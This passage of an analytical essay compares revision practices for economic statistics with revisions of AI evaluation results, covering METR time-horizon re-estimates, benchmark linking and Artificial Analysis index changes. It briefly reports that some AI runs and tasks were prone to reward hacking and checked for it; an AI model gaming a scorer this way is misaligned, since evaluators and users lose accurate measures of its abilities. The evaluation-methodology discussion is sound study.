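The third difference is independence. BLS doesn't benefit from a high jobs figure, but AI developers often test their own models. They gain from high scores on most benchmarks and from low scores on dangerous-capability evaluations, so they have a reason to look hardest for the errors that hurt them. The IMF faces a similar problem with governments, because it decides on loans using data that the borrowers report. One reason Carson and colleagues give for an agreed revisions policy is the need to tell genuine revisions from politically motivated ones.

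Several of the rules work without any of these advantages. An evaluator can keep old results, mark provisional ones, explain each change and admit mistakes promptly, even if no final value exists. A published policy is probably more useful when the producer has a stake in the result. For example, a developer that has promised to recheck a sample of passes along with the failures can't quietly recheck only the failures.

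A fixed revision schedule is harder to apply to AI evaluations. Economic data arrive on known dates, but nobody knows when a reader will find the next wrong answer key. Evaluators can plan reviews and new versions, but they will still need to make many changes when faults are found. Statistical offices' rules for handling mistakes are therefore likely to be more useful to them than the revision calendar. Telling users how large a revision to expect is harder still, because that takes a long record of comparable revisions.

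## How far do first results move, and can the movement be predicted?

Economists have saved old estimates of economic growth for decades, so they can check how far first estimates usually move. In a revision study, they compare many first estimates with later ones, measure the typical size of a revision, and test whether anyone could have predicted the revisions from information available at the time. If so, users could have improved on the first estimates.

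AI evaluators have a much shorter record. METR's time horizons are probably the most useful case, because METR has revised them more than once and published the old and new values side by side. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. AISI's horizons use an 80% success rate.

### The revision triangle

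A revision study starts with a table. Each row is one thing measured, such as growth in one quarter or the ability of one AI model, and each column is a publication date. Later rows start further to the right, so the filled cells form a rough triangle. The table here shows time horizons in minutes. The August 2025 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which listed them when GPT-5 came out, and the others come from METR.

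| Model | August 2025 | January 2026, old method | January 2026, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | 110 | 109 | Not re-estimated |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 289 | 320 |

Each row shows how one result changed. GPT-5's estimate hardly moved until METR changed its method, and then it rose by 55%. Each column shows how models compare within one vintage. Using the newest figure for each model instead would make Claude Opus 4.5's horizon 2.9 times Grok 4's, but the ratio is 2.7 on the old method, the only one that covers both.

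### Three ways to measure revisions

Let Rᵢ be the later figure minus the first figure for row i, and n the number of rows. Revision studies usually report three averages:

mean revision = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

mean absolute revision = (1/n) Σ |Rᵢ|

root mean square revision = √((1/n) Σ Rᵢ²)

The mean revision shows whether first figures tend to be too low or too high. Because upward and downward revisions cancel out, it can be zero even when every figure moves a lot. The mean absolute revision ignores direction and gives the typical size of a revision. The root mean square revision also ignores direction but gives extra weight to large revisions.

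Faust, Rogers and Wright (2000), in *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements*, calculated all three measures for the G-7 economies by comparing the first published growth figure for each quarter with the figure on record in April 1999. For British growth from 1988 to 1997, the mean revision was +0.22 percentage points, the mean absolute revision 0.40 and the root mean square revision 0.73. The American figures were 0.02, 0.26 and 0.33. These are quarterly rates, so the annual equivalents are about four times as large.

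British first estimates were therefore too low on average, while American ones had almost no bias. The British root mean square revision is 1.8 times the mean absolute revision. If revisions followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be about 1.25, which is close to the American one. A few very large revisions must account for much of the British total, so a user who expected a typical revision of 0.4 points would occasionally have seen a much larger one.

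### News or noise?

Mankiw and Shapiro's *News or Noise?* (1986) describes two extreme explanations for revisions. In the first, the early figure is the true value plus measurement error (noise), which later figures remove. In the second, the early figure is already the best forecast the statistical office could make with the information it had, and it changes only because new information (news) arrives.

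The two explanations make different predictions. Let X be the first figure, Y the final one and e the difference between them, so that

X = Y + e, and the revision is R = Y − X = −e.

If e is noise, it has nothing to do with the true value Y. But it is part of X, so an unusually high first figure is probably high partly because of a positive error, and will tend to fall. An unusually low one will tend to rise. Researchers test for this by fitting a straight line,

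R = α + βX + u,

where α is a constant and u is whatever the line leaves unexplained. Under pure noise the slope is

β = −Var(e) / (Var(Y) + Var(e)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The slope is negative, and its size is the share of the variation in first figures that comes from error. If the revisions are news, the first figure already contains everything it could tell us about the final one. Then β is zero, and so is α.

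Comparing the spread of first and final figures is also a quick check that needs no regression. Noisy first figures are more spread out than the final ones because noise adds variation, while first figures that are good forecasts are less spread out because they leave out whatever the forecaster can't know yet.

### What the test found for economic growth

Mankiw and Shapiro applied these tests to American gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP, for the 28 quarters from 1976 to 1982. They had five estimates for each quarter, the earliest from 15 days before the quarter ended and the "final" one from February 1985.

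The revisions to real growth were large. The change from the estimate made 15 days after the quarter ended to the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points at an annual rate. If the early estimate was zero, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would be above 2%.

But these revisions were almost impossible to predict. When Mankiw and Shapiro regressed them on the early estimate, the slope was −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. Interest rates, share prices and the season didn't help predict them either. The standard deviation of the estimates also rose, from 3.8 points for the earliest to 4.6 for the final ones, as the news explanation predicts. One small revision, from 45 to 75 days after the quarter, was predictable because it was usually upward, but Mankiw and Shapiro thought this might be a statistical fluke.

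Early estimates can therefore be good even when later revisions are large. The estimates may have been good because BEA's statisticians met to adjust the numbers before release. Earlier research had found noise in first figures for the American money supply, and Mankiw and Shapiro suggest that the Federal Reserve was reluctant to use its judgment on a quantity it was also responsible for controlling.

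Faust and colleagues repeated the test with up to 33 years of data per country and found large differences between countries. The last column of the table shows the share of the variation in revisions that the first figure alone could have predicted.

| Country | Mean revision | Mean absolute revision | Root mean square revision | Slope β | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.10 | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.10 | 2% |
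| France | +0.01 | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 7% |
| Canada | +0.18 | 0.58 | 0.81 | −0.39 | 27% |
| Germany | +0.11 | 0.69 | 0.97 | −0.48 | 40% |
| Japan | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.83 | −0.41 | 42% |
| United Kingdom | +0.30 | 0.84 | 1.14 | −0.52 | 52% |
| Italy | +0.11 | 0.59 | 0.85 | −0.64 | 62% |

The British equation was R = 0.44 − 0.52X, where X is the first figure for quarterly growth and R is the predicted revision in percentage points. It predicted that a first figure of 2% would be cut by 0.6 points, to 1.4%, and that a fall of 1% would be revised up by almost one point, to about zero. Britain published its first figures unusually quickly, about 26 days after the quarter ended, but speed can't be the main explanation for this pattern because the United States took only 30 days.

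To test whether people could have used the pattern in the old data at the time, Faust and colleagues went through the quarters in order and adjusted each first figure using only the revisions from earlier quarters. This cut the mean square error of the British figures by more than half and of the Japanese figures by about a third, but made the American figures slightly worse. These results slightly overstate how well the method would have worked, because the test assumes that final figures are available after a year, and they usually take longer.

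The test can include anything else that people knew when the first figure came out. In Japan, the last growth figure before a national election was later cut by about 0.3 points more than other figures, or over one point at an annual rate. Faust and colleagues point out that this need not be political manipulation, since companies may delay investment before elections in a way the early estimates missed. They found no such election effect in Britain, Canada or the United States.

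### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has paid skilled people to do most of these tasks and timed them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and re-score them where necessary. The first published figure therefore already includes one round of corrections.

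METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (It has nothing to do with the slope in the news-or-noise test.) A time horizon can therefore change because the model's results changed, because the tasks or their human times changed, or because METR fitted the curve differently.

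### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of another 53. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, had faulty scoring or were easy to reward hack. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

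METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a widely used framework from AISI. It made new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

METR's table gives the old and new values for seven models. The last column is the log revision, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old one.

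| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Log revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.43 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +0.07 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.10 |

Logs are better here because a doubling from 5 to 10 minutes counts the same as a doubling from 5 to 10 hours. In minutes, the mean revision is +21, almost entirely because of the newest models, and GPT-4's horizon could fall by half with little effect on the average.

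The new method left horizons almost unchanged on average. The mean log revision is −0.04, which corresponds to multiplying the old value by 0.96. But the horizons of individual models moved a lot. The mean absolute log revision is 0.33, so a typical estimate moved up or down by a factor of about 1.4, and the root mean square is 0.42, a factor of 1.5.

The near-zero mean is weak evidence that revisions leave results unchanged on average, because it depends on which models were chosen. Results for all five models from 2025 rose, by 23% on average (as a geometric mean), and results for the two versions of GPT-4 fell enough to cancel this out. Even if the seven models had been an independent random sample, the data would be compatible with a true mean factor anywhere from about 0.63 to 1.46. They were neither independent nor random, since METR chose models that were still available and had been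 near the frontier, and two of the seven are versions of the same model.

### Why the trend changed more than the average

The mean also doesn't show the revision's most important effect, which was to make the trend steeper. Estimated time horizons fell for the oldest models and rose for the newest. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which implies that horizons grow 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

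METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence about the new method's effect. METR had no new estimates for its earliest models, so it combined their old values with new values for later ones.

Users who care about the trend would therefore want to know whether revisions depend on a model's release date, which the usual three averages can't show. This matters less for economic growth, because an error in one quarter's figure usually has little to do with where the quarter falls in the series. For AI models, release date and ability are closely correlated, so any revision that favors stronger models will change the apparent speed of progress.

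### Neither news nor noise

When METR revised its estimates, high values tended to rise and low values to fall, the opposite of what we would expect if the first estimates had been mostly noise. Regressing the seven log revisions on the logs of the old values gives a slope of +0.26, whereas noise would produce a negative slope. But without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope is +0.03, so almost the whole pattern comes from what is essentially one old model.

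Those two revisions may also exaggerate how much the assessment of GPT-4 changed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a log scale. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI models barely rose. A slight improvement can therefore move a model across much of this range, and going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes is the largest of the seven log revisions, but because it lies within this range, it may reflect only a small difference in performance.

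The larger problem with the test is that METR changed what it was measuring. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new horizons estimate a slightly different quantity. This change neither removes measurement error nor adds information about the old quantity. Mankiw and Shapiro avoided a similar problem with changes to the definition of GNP by using figures that BEA had recalculated under one definition. When they added older quarters, some revisions became predictable, but they suspected that imperfect adjustments for changed definitions were the cause.

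For METR, the nearest equivalent would be to estimate all the models using only the 102 tasks that appear unchanged in both sets. That would isolate the effects of new runs and new software, but it would leave fewer long tasks, so the estimates for the strongest models would be very uncertain.

METR separated some of the causes by running a few models in both software systems. With the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. With the new tasks, it was 116 and 119. The new tasks raised o3's estimate in both systems, while the software had a smaller effect whose direction depended on the tasks. Some of the software differences were probably real, since o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was higher in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria.

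METR also reports that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. Six of the seven do, and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is just outside. This is a fairly easy test to pass, partly because an interval can be very wide, as with the old one for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. The intervals also describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks stayed the same.

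### The March 2026 correction

The next change was a correction in the strict sense. On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a mistake in the way it fitted the curves. Regularization is a technique that stops a statistical fit from becoming too extreme when data are scarce, usually by adding a penalty. METR explains that its program had been choosing h and β for each model to maximize

C · Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)] − β²,

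where S is the share of runs in which the model passed a task, p is the chance of success that the curve predicts, and w reduces the influence of groups of similar tasks. The sum measures how well the curve fits the results. The last term, β², is the penalty, and C sets how much weight the fit gets relative to it. C had been 10. METR raised it to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The penalty had made every curve shallower than the data warranted. A shallow curve drops slowly, so for a strong model it reaches 50% at a longer task. METR's equation implies that

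50% horizon = 80% horizon × 4^(1/β).

For example, if a model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 4 hours with a β of 1 and about 7.2 hours with a shallower β of 0.7. In METR's data, the mistake made 80% horizons too short and the 50% horizons of strong models too long. The 50% horizons of weak models tended to be slightly too short.

The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes about two weeks after METR first published it. Both columns of the January table contain the same mistake, so it partly cancels out of the log revisions, but the January figures for the newest models were still too high.

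Someone who inspected the code could have predicted the direction of this correction for every model, but nobody could have forecast it from the size of the first estimates alone. METR already had all the information it needed to get the figure right, unlike an economist waiting for tax records.

### Claude Opus 4.6 under other assumptions

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much other reasonable choices would change its estimates. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was the most sensitive to these choices because the model was the closest to solving all the available tasks. The first two rows below are published estimates, and the others are from experiments that did not replace the official figure.

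| Calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First estimate, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes |
| After the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | About 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

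METR doubts that contamination explains the figure for private tasks, even though anyone can find the other 15% or so of the tasks online. Most of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. The newer model is also good at similar tasks elsewhere, and simple checks found no sign that it had memorized these few. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%. The difference more likely shows that a handful of tasks can change a frontier model's estimate by 40%.

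The 9-hour figure is lower than the original estimate, which is odd because it comes from counting some of the model's failures as passes. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, and these failures made the fitted curve shallower. Replacing them with passes made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length. A model that improved only on easy tasks could therefore get a lower time horizon. METR (2026) describes a related problem: doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Both happen because a curve with two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately.

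The adjustment for human times is closest to the noise that economists test for. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Tasks at the top of the range are therefore probably there partly because someone was unusually slow or an expert overestimated the time. These errors make the longest tasks look longer than they are, which raises the measured horizons of the models that can do them.

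To estimate the effect of random error in the task lengths, METR added more of it, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, but the method is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as the data already contained, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

Correcting this problem alone, with better human times, should lower the horizons of the strongest models. However, METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes tasks look too short because people who gave up or failed might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The two adjustments go in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether together they would raise or lower horizons.

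ErnestScribbler also found that the trend is much more stable than the horizons. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all task times by the same factor shifts every model's horizon equally, so the slope doesn't change. The change of tasks in January, however, had shortened the doubling time by about 20% because it affected old and new models differently. An error in human times could also affect them differently if METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

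### Time horizons above 16 hours

The tests could establish little about the strongest models, as the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Every value in the table above lies inside that interval. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific estimate literally.

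When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. No task was longer than 30 hours, and few came close. If a model passes almost every task, there are hardly any failures to show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

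This resembles a provisional label, but METR did not say that a better figure for those models would follow. It is also not a forecast that the figures are too high, because they could be too low. A model with an estimated horizon of 20 hours might really have a horizon of 10 hours or 60.

METR published a larger update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful.

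Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit. But programming tasks with automatic scoring and open-ended tasks with human judges measure partly different abilities, so a change in a model's figure between the two sets is not purely a revision of the old figure. The change may result more from the difference in tasks than from an error in the first estimate.

### What a proper study of AI tests would need

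METR has published more of the necessary data than most evaluators. Its results for both the old and new task sets are public, and its website has a dated list of changes. A study would need the same kind of data from other evaluators, including every published score and its date. It would also need the results for individual tasks. Without these, a researcher can see that a score changed but can't recalculate it under one set of rules.

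The record should include rechecks that found no problem. Evaluators are more likely to announce a large correction than an uneventful check, so a study based only on announced corrections would overestimate how far scores move. For the same reason, evaluators should choose some models at random for re-estimation and keep testing them even after better models have replaced them.

Each revision also needs a recorded cause. An average across revisions caused by wrong answer keys, larger token budgets and new tasks would predict none of them well. Ideally, an evaluator would change one thing at a time on at least a few models, as METR did when it compared the two software systems. Researchers could then test for noise using only the revisions that don't change how the score is defined.

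They would also have to choose a later date for comparison, since AI scores have no final value. They could measure how far scores have moved after six months and again after two years. Besides the first score, the regression could include facts known at publication, such as whether the developer ran the test, whether the score was a record and how close it was to the maximum. If scores from developers' own tests reliably fell later, readers would have a reason to discount new scores from such tests.

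The small number of models is a serious limitation. The seven log revisions have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so estimating the average to within about 10% would take nearly 80 independent revisions. Mankiw and Shapiro worried that their sample of 28 quarters was too small.

Retesting 80 models in a single update would not be enough to predict how far results will move in the next one. One change of tasks or one programming mistake affects all the models together, so the 80 results are closer to a single observation. METR's list of changes since 2025 includes only a few such events, and each had a different cause.

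## How can scores from different versions of a test be compared?

When METR changed its tasks, it re-estimated time horizons for only some of its models and combined these with its old estimates for the rest. Most evaluators who change a test also have to compare old results with new ones, and a model that scored 60 on the old version may score 50 on the new one only because the new questions are harder. Running every old model on the new version would solve this, but developers have withdrawn many of them.

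### Re-running all the models, or some of them

If only the grading has changed, the evaluator can re-grade stored responses instead of converting old scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI graders for three of the tests in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on about ten benchmarks, and updated a fourth test. It then switched all its published scores to the new method. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

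If a new version of a test adds questions, models have to be run on them, which adds to the cost. An evaluator who can't re-run every model can run a smaller group, called a bridging set, on the new version and use those models' scores on both versions to estimate how the two scales correspond. This is called linking. The bridging set should include weak and strong models from several developers, because a new version can be harder for some kinds of model than for others.

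Revising a test can change some models' scores much more than others', as happened with AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and repaired faulty ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, but the median drop was only 0.6, so a few models must have fallen much further than the rest. Adding 2 points to every new score would therefore overcorrect most of them. Artificial Analysis warns in *Intelligence Benchmarking* that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

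### Linking by difference or by ratio

Suppose models A and B score 40 and 60 on the old version of a test, and 30 and 50 on the new one. Model C is newer and was tested only on the new version, where it scored 55. What would it have scored on the old version?

Both bridging models lost 10 points, so one method is to add 10 to 55, which gives 65. Another is to use the ratio of old score to new, which is 1.33 for A and 1.2 for B, an average of about 1.27. Multiplying 55 by this average gives about 69.7.

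The table applies both methods to other new scores. The last column uses a statistical model of ability and difficulty, explained below.

| Score on the new version | Constant difference | Average ratio | Ability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| 40 | 50 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| 55 (model C) | 65 | 69.7 | 65.1 |
| 80 | 90 | 101.3 | 85.9 |

The methods agree to within a point for a model halfway between A and B. C is only five points above B, and they already disagree by almost five points. At 80, the ratio gives an impossible score of over 100%. (The constant difference would do the same for any new score above 90.)

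The choice of method therefore matters most for models outside the range of the bridging set. This is a problem because the newest models, which people most want to compare with the past, are usually the strongest and may fall outside that range. A good fit inside the range doesn't show which method is right beyond it. The constant difference fits A and B perfectly and the ability model fits them almost as well, but the two methods differ by four points at 80.

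If the old version still works, the evaluator can avoid the extrapolation by running C on it. If the old version was faulty, it makes more sense to convert old scores to the new scale. Estimating a new model's score on the first version of FrontierMath, for example, would mean guessing how many of the model's correct answers would not have matched the old answer key.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

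The ability model comes from item response theory, a set of methods that makers of school and university entrance exams use to keep scores comparable when the questions change. A common version gives the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. METR's curve has a similar form, but item response theory estimates difficulty from the results instead of using human times.

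We can simplify the example by treating each version of the test as one large question with a discrimination of 1, and setting the old version's difficulty to 0. A's old score of 40% then implies an ability of ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, and B's 60% implies +0.41. A's new score implies that the new version is harder by 0.44, and B's implies 0.41, for an average of 0.42. C's 55% on the new version puts its ability 0.20 above that version's difficulty, at 0.62, which corresponds to about 65% on the old version.

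With many models and benchmarks, a computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as enough models have scores on more than one to connect them. The scale has no natural zero, so somebody has to choose a reference point. The blogger datamager linked four versions of the Intelligence Index this way and set OpenAI's o1 at 1200. On the resulting scale, GPT-5 scores 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1900. Over roughly the same period, the top score on the Intelligence Index itself fell from 69 to 61 because Artificial Analysis added harder tests.

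datamager kept the abilities of old models fixed and used them to work out the difficulty of new benchmarks. Old scores therefore never change when a benchmark is added, but this is true by design and doesn't show that they are right. A better sign is that when datamager re-measured old models on a new set of benchmarks, their scores stayed within 1%.

Holding the old models' ability estimates constant also preserves any errors in them. If contamination inflated those models' scores, they will do worse on a new test than their estimated abilities predict. The method will then overestimate the test's difficulty, and with it the ability of every new model that does well on the test. Errors also build up along a chain of versions. If each link has an independent error of about 2 points, three links have a combined error of about 3.5 points.

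A linked scale can be reliable for ranking models but unreliable for measuring how fast they improve. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a similar method to combine 4,605 benchmark scores into one measure of quality, then estimated how fast the price of AI fell at constant quality. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (0.998, where 1 means no change). But it changed the spacing between them enough to move the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with an estimated decline of 0.73 log points a year.

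The linking method can change too. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the underlying work "just an early attempt". Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes the index's switch to a different statistical model with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Anyone who cites a score from a linked index still needs to give the score's date.

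### Starting a new series

An evaluator can also declare a break between versions instead of converting scores. Artificial Analysis did this in January 2026 with version 4.0 of its index. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, top models scored 50 or below on the new version, compared with 73 on the previous one. A break is the right choice when the new test measures something substantially different, because converted scores would then seem more precise than they are.

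Readers can still use scores from before and after a version change if they can see both series. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields and enters "N/A" for models that have no score on the newer version. Anyone who wants to try to link the two versions can use the models with both scores as a bridging set.

### GPT-6 Astra and version 4.2

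Artificial Analysis has published nine versions of its index in 2026, counting minor ones. The timing of version 4.2 drew attention to how such changes can affect rankings. According to an interview by 장 (2026) for ZDNet Korea, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 61 on September 3, ranking it below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later, version 4.2 moved GPT-6 Astra up to second place.

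For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase, a private test built around long office projects, and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy. The weight of tests with private questions or answers doubled to 40%. The company also corrected errors in one test's answer keys and stopped another test from failing code that was correct but slow. Its announcement doesn't separate the effect of these corrections from that of the new content, so it is unclear which raised Astra's rank.

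Version 4.3 followed within days and replaced two more tests. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 on that version, tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1, and 57 on version 5 in October. A chart joining the three scores would make Astra appear to get worse and then partly recover, when only the test had changed.

Artificial Analysis explained that it had been working on the changes for months and had deliberately held them back to keep the index stable during major launches. It released some of them early because the best models were improving so quickly. In the interview, its co-founder George Cameron denied that the update was a reaction to any particular event. (The question was about a Korean company whose high score on the index had caused a dispute.)

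This account is plausible, and the changes look like improvements, but their timing is still a problem. If an evaluator is more likely to update a test after a result that looks wrong, the published rankings will drift toward what people already expected, even if each change is sensible.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and version 5

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 55 on version 4.3.2, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth. Version 5 came out on October 27, about a week after the model's debut. Pearl (2026) reported in Gizmodo's *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* that Kimi's score then fell to 46 and its rank to ninth.

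Artificial Analysis (2026) also announced that the gap between the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and the overall leader had grown from 3 points to 12. Both figures include Kimi as an open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Among models with released weights, the gap was 12 points on the old version and 26 on the new one. The 12-point gap from before Kimi's debut and the 12-point gap on version 5 describe different models on different tests, so the matching figures don't show that the gap stayed the same.

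Scores on individual tests only partly support the obvious explanation for Kimi's fall, which is that developers can train models on public questions but not on private ones, and version 5 raised the weight of private tests from 45% to 60%. In a weighted average, each test's contribution to the overall gap is its weight times the difference in scores. The table shows this contribution for four tests that were new or revised in version 5. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from 杨 (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews.

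| Test | Private | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | No | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard questions) | No | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | Yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | Yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests account for almost all of the 12-point gap between Kimi and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. About 6.9 points come from the two public tests and 4.7 from the two private ones. Kimi trailed the leader at least as much on public questions as on private ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also did badly on FrontierCode, scoring 25.7%.

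A difference in subject matter explains this pattern at least as well. Two of the four tests are about science. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had been talking to Chinese AI companies and wrote that they had not prioritized math and science.

Training on public questions could still have helped Kimi on the four tests that Artificial Analysis dropped or replaced with a public successor, since all four had public questions. A fairer check would compare Kimi's results on the private questions in AA-Omniscience with its results on the test's public subset, which Artificial Analysis adjusted to match the private questions in difficulty.

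Kimi's fall also shows the limits of linking. A formula that gives higher new scores to models with higher old scores could not have predicted that several models would overtake Kimi. The gap between a single model's scores at low and maximum reasoning effort can also change unpredictably. Between versions 4.3 and 5, it doubled for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 10 points to 20, but grew by less than half for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 20 to 29. No constant difference or ratio between old and new scores fits both models. A single ability score would not predict Kimi's results well either, because Kimi leads every model on the programming and computing tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scores little more than half as much as the leader on HLE-Diamond.

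### Should an index keep changing?

Cameron's defense is that an index has to change as the abilities of AI models change, and that scores and ranks naturally move as a result. An index that had kept its 2024 tests would now give nearly every leading model the same score. Cameron also points out that the company applies the same tests to every model.

The objection is that readers mistake a change in rank for a change in the model. The subheading of Pearl's article said that Kimi was "no longer the fourth best AI model in the world", although the model had not changed in the past week. The article did explain the new tests, but many people see only the headline or the leaderboard.

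Cameron's argument is a good reason to change the tests, but it doesn't make scores from different versions comparable. Artificial Analysis now seems to accept this, because it launched a second measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5. The Progress Index uses item response theory to put models from different years on one scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses this index to chart capability over time, while the Intelligence Index still ranks current models. This division makes sense, although the Progress Index depends on the same assumptions as other linked scales.

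Comparisons of when models reached the same level depend less on those assumptions. datamager found that open-weight models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5 came out. Stretching one part of the scale would change a gap measured in points, but not the date when one model caught up with another. The date could still change if the tests covered different skills.

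## How should a changed or provisional result be published and flagged?

Artificial Analysis announced each new version of its index, so readers could find out why a score had changed. OpenAI gave readers less information about changes to its GPT-6 Astra scores. It launched the model on September 3, 2026, altered several scores in the launch post that afternoon, and had changed some of them back by the next evening. Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the page to trace these changes for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

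### The GPT-6 Astra launch post

| Score | First archived copy | Later copies | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
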